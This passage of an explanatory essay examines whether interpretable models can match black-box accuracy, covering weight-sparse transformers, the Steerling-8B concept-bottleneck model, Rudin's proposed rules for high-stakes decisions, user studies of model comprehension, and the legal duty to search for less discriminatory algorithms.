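No such trend appears for facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions, and used them to test models whose sizes and release dates were public. If facts became more compressible as fast as skills do, the share of correct answers at a given model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Model size predicted the scores well.

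### Readable language models

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model readable by removing most of its connections. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

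The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close quoted text. For each one, they froze parts of the model at their average values until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

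Another circuit tracks nested brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal weakens as the text gets longer. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that long lists would cause mistakes, and they did, even in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers have not managed to keep them readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, and do not expect them ever to match the best language models. Working out each circuit by hand took about a day, and the circuits cover only a few narrow tasks.

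Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of such a model people could describe without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a large text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. A rule counted only if, on new text, restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

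About 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a short description that worked, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Sparsity therefore helps a great deal, but most of the sparse model's non-zero weights still have no such description.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used an approach closer to concept bottlenecks, on a much larger model. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). An ordinary transformer first processes the text. A concept module then splits the result into contributions from about 33,000 named concepts, roughly three times as many unnamed ones, and a remainder. Each possible next token's score is exactly the sum of these contributions.

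To train the named concepts, the researchers built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text by topic and style. Each prediction uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. A user can see which concepts contributed most to a passage, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

The concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions, but some of them are unnamed, so the share with readable labels is smaller. The researchers kept the remainder that falls outside the concepts because the model was clearly less capable without it. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Everything the transformer does before the concept module is as opaque as in any other language model.

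Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, averaged between 48.2% (Llama 2) and 67.3% (OLMo 2). Those models were trained with two to 16 times as much computation, so the difference does not show how much performance is lost by making a model readable. In smaller experiments with and without the concept module, Madsen and colleagues found that the module only slightly changed how prediction error depended on computation, and that the loss in performance did not grow with model size.

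That score puts Steerling-8B ahead of Llama 2, released in 2023, but almost 16 points behind OLMo 2, released a year later. The general-purpose models that most people use are larger and better still. Whether a readable language model performs as well as a complex one therefore depends on when they are compared, as well as on the tolerance.

Rudin does not extend the claim to language models. She told AIhub in August 2026 that researchers have no idea yet how to make large ones interpretable, because "we don't know what interpretability means for them". Her argument from noise was about loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems.

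Text is noisy too, in that nobody can be sure of the next word. Madsen and colleagues extrapolated the results of ordinary language models to unlimited size and data, and found that the remaining uncertainty was about the same as in a choice between six equally likely tokens. But language models train on trillions of tokens, which is enough to learn complex patterns despite the noise. Small improvements in predicting the next word can also lead to large differences in what a model can do.

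## Should a complex model be ruled out until a simple one has been sought?

In 2019 Rudin proposed two rules for organisations that use or sell complex models for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment.

The stronger rule would ban a black box for certain decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box when such a model exists could count as false advertising. Rudin thinks the rule could at least stop companies from selling black-box models that predict reoffending, and possibly some that score credit. If the rule were too broad, though, companies might leave fields where machine learning could help. Since a company can't easily charge for each use of a public formula, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model.

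The weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It would therefore have to try those methods, and could be criticised for a careless attempt. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth having.

A company whose model is a black box only because it is secret could comply with the stronger rule by publishing the model. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS suggests that people would be able to read that model if it were published.

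### Who has to prove what

Anyone can prove a breach of the stronger rule by producing an interpretable model that performs as well as the black box on fresh cases. But Rudin makes organisations responsible for using a black box only when no such model exists, and they can rarely prove that, because even an exact search covers only one type of model and the columns already in the table. If developers had to prove it, the rule would ban almost every black box. A more workable version would require a documented search and let outsiders challenge the result with a better simple model.

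The weaker rule requires only test results, which the developer can supply. But the developer decides how hard to look for a simple model. A company that runs an untuned CART model and reports that it scores ten points below the complex model would comply. The threat of criticism discourages this only if outsiders can get the data and repeat the comparison.

On small datasets, the burden of proof can decide which model is chosen. Suppose a black box has an error rate one percentage point lower than a simple model's on 1,000 test cases, and the two disagree on 10% of cases. The margin of error on that difference is about two points either way. The black box's owner can't show that it is better, and a challenger can't rule out that the simple model is three points worse, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. With 100,000 test cases, the margin shrinks to 0.2 points, and the same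 one-point difference would be enough to show that the black box is better.

### Time, money and accuracy

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agree with Rudin that high stakes justify extra effort, but they find the argument against the trade-off incomplete because Rudin gives no independent reason to believe that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. The theorems do leave the second claim open, but the stronger rule doesn't depend on that claim, because it bans a black box only where a good interpretable model exists. If such models are rarer than Rudin thinks, the rule would ban fewer black boxes, and developers would more often search for an interpretable model without finding one.

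Crook and colleagues also argue that some domains contain patterns too complex for simple models. Engineers spent decades designing features for images and language by hand, but networks that learned their own features then outperformed the hand-designed ones. People recognise objects easily but can't explain how in terms of pixels. The argument is persuasive for raw signals, where Rudin proposes structured networks instead of small models, but less so for tables whose columns already have a meaning.

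Their other main objection is that a good simple model may exist but take too long to find. They therefore restate the trade-off: within a fixed development time, a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get a more explainable model, while extra time can improve both. They add that a fair comparison would allow as much time for explaining the complex model as for building the simple one. Faster search programs such as PRAXIS have since weakened the objection for small trees, but designing good features still takes experts' time.

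Delay also has a drawback, since some system has to make the decisions in the meantime. If a hospital had to keep using NEWS for two years while it looked for a better score that nurses could add up, it would go without the more accurate boosted trees in that time. A ban on complex models until the search was over would have this effect, but Rudin's wording would not, because it applies only when an equally good interpretable model already exists.

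Critics may also object that the developer has to pay for the search. Rudin replies that in high-stakes work, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. But the company pays the analysts, while other people suffer from the flaws. In Rudin's example, a prisoner serves years too long because of a data-entry mistake in an overly complicated risk score, and the company that sold the score loses nothing. That is a good reason to make the seller pay for the search. Making a small clinic pay when it builds its own model is less fair, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models.

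A model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 10,000 more mistakes per million decisions. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, point out that in healthcare such mistakes can mean wrong or delayed diagnoses. They think accuracy clearly comes first for some purposes. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They put accuracy first there because researchers can check its predictions by experiment.

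Regulators could limit the loss by setting a strict tolerance, but then the rule would ban fewer black boxes. In TabArena, cutting the tolerance from one AUC point to half a point reduces the EBM's ties on yes-or-no datasets from 20 to 12. A readable model might also prevent mistakes that don't show up in test results. Rudin reports that typing errors are common in the data entered into COMPAS, and a judge who can redo a simple model's sum has a better chance of noticing one. This benefit depends on whether people understand simple models well enough to catch such errors.

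### Do people find simple models easier to understand?

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this in two studies, each with 168 people in the United States. One study involved people who worked in schools and models that predicted whether a student would fail. The other involved people who worked in real estate and models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

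Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a linear formula or a tree diagram, and one random forest. Some saw the forest with SHAP, a method that shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction. For each model, participants guessed its prediction for one student or house and named the feature that most affected its predictions overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

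People did about equally well on both tasks with either type of model, and none of the differences was statistically significant (p-values between 0.09 and 0.30). Bell and colleagues' own statistics show that participants in both studies found the interpretable models significantly *more* confusing, although their paper reports no difference on either of the two ratings.

People had particular trouble with the tree diagram. Of the 76 people who saw the housing tree, 30 said the living area mattered most, 24 said the size of the house above ground and 20 said its official grade. But 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear formula chose the grade. Bell and colleagues think many people simply picked a feature from the top of the tree or from one of its ends.

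The design probably favoured the black box, because every participant, including those who saw the forest without SHAP, got a display that shaded the features by overall importance. Participants could name the most important feature from the shading alone, and a formula or diagram only added more to read. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that the question confused some participants, and that the participants had nothing at stake. Grote and Buchholz add that participants in such studies are new to the models, so any information overload might fade with practice. They also object that the participants are usually not experts, but this applies less here because Bell and colleagues recruited by industry.

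Bell and colleagues also found that the best interpretable model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the best black box's on both datasets. The gap was larger on a measure that mattered more for the housing task, because assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Among the quarter that each model ranked highest, XGBoost was correct for about 85% and the best interpretable model for about 78%. But the forest that participants saw also scored 78%, so the study did not test how well people understood the most accurate model.

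These results weaken the case for Rudin's rules if the aim is to help the people who use a model every day. The rules could still help an auditor who checks a whole formula for errors, or a rejected applicant who wants to recalculate a score, but the study tested neither use.

### A similar claim in discrimination law

US discrimination law already has a rule about alternatives that might exist. Under the disparate impact doctrine, which covers employment, lending and housing, people can challenge a policy that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The firm can reply that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The challenger can still win by producing an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller disparity.

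Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, connect this doctrine to the Rashomon effect. Equally accurate models can approve different shares of each group, so a less discriminatory one may well exist, and a lender that fails to adopt it risks liability. They recommend that developers record what they want from a model besides accuracy, and how much money, staff and data they had for the search, so that an auditor could judge whether they had looked hard enough. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have a duty to search, which would shift the burden the same way as Rudin's proposals. It also warns that a standard of "equal accuracy" assumes that accuracy is a stable and reliable measure.

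Producing an alternative model does not prove that it will do as well in future. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old data and everyone who has applied since. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless. A court usually has no fresh data that neither side has seen, so Laufer and colleagues argue that it must judge whether an alternative can *reasonably be projected* to do as well in future. They suggest more caution when the alternative is much more complex than the original.

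A challenger who offers a simpler model has an easier task, because a small model has little room to memorise data. With 20 yes-or-no features and 100,000 rows, there is a 95% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality, that the training error of every eight-leaf tree is within about 1.3 percentage points of its true error rate. This holds even if the challenger tried every such tree, provided the features were fixed beforehand and new cases come from the same source. With 1,000 rows the margin is about 13 points, so the court would still need to see the model tested on fresh cases.

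Laufer and colleagues also show that an alternative model can exist but be of little practical use. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in each of two groups, of whom 300 in one and 200 in the other would repay. Its model approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, so it scores 80 points, the difference between the two rates. A rule that approves only 200 applicants from each group, all of whom would repay, also scores 80 points (80% minus 0%), and it approves both groups at the same rate. But to apply that rule, the lender would need to know in advance who would repay. Laufer and colleagues warn that their result does not mean such models are always available or easy to find.

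They prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, even for a firm with full information about its applicants. But such a firm can efficiently find a rule close to the best one, so NP-hardness is a poor reason not to search. For small trees, even approximate answers can be hard to compute, so the speed of programs like PRAXIS is a better response to the objection that searching is too hard.

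### When has a developer searched enough?

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a way to decide when to stop. A firm repeats a randomised training procedure, keeps the models that are accurate enough and records the lowest disparity so far. After t models, the chance that the next one will beat the record is at most

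1 − ( (t − 1)/α + 1 )^(−1/(t − 1)).

With probability at least 1 − α, this limit holds at every t, so the firm can check it after each model and stop whenever it likes. For α = 5%, the limit is 7.4% after 100 models and 1.0% after 1,000. If the best model so far has a four-point gap in approval rates, the next one can reduce it by four points at most. The average gain from training one more is therefore at most 0.3 points after 100 models and 0.04 points after 1,000. The firm stops when this falls below a threshold that reflects the cost of training. (When the firm can only estimate each model's disparity from limited data, the guarantee needs a further assumption about how far the estimates flatter the best model.)

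In tests on credit, employment and housing data, the average gain from training another model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. Hays and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same method to show that they had searched hard enough for an accurate model. A developer could apply it to simple models by training many of them and recording the lowest error.

Such a certificate would cover only the developer's training procedure, such as CART. It shows that another run is unlikely to be worthwhile, which is much weaker than showing that no good simple model exists. But a court could reasonably accept it as evidence of effort, especially if the developer had tried several kinds of simple model.

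The default also matters in statistical tests. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a test that starts from the hypothesis that a less discriminatory alternative to a firm's algorithm does not exist. The test rejects this hypothesis only if the evidence against it is strong enough, so it will usually favour the firm when there is little data. A similar test for simple models would likewise favour the owner of the black box when data are scarce.

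Someone may also find an alternative only after a firm has deployed its model. Laufer and colleagues consider a case in which two models looked identical during development but later data show that the one the firm rejected is less discriminatory. They think it is fairer to judge whether the firm did wrong using data from before deployment, while later data are useful for deciding what it should do next. The same distinction would suit simple models. If a program released in 2026 finds a readable decision tree as accurate as a black box from 2020, the owner may have a duty to switch without having been at fault for using the black box until then.

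None of the laws that these researchers discuss requires a firm to search for a simpler model. In 2019, Rudin read the EU's data-protection law as requiring only an explanation of an automated decision. US credit laws require lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, which they can try to do for a complex model too. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and a well-documented complex model might meet that standard.

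Hays and colleagues find no consistent answer to how much a search should cost, even for less discriminatory models, where the doctrine is decades old. US courts don't seem to expect firms to bear significant costs, but firms can't reject an alternative merely because it costs something. The US housing department stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then wrote in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative. In April 2025 an executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies, so federal pressure to search has probably weakened.
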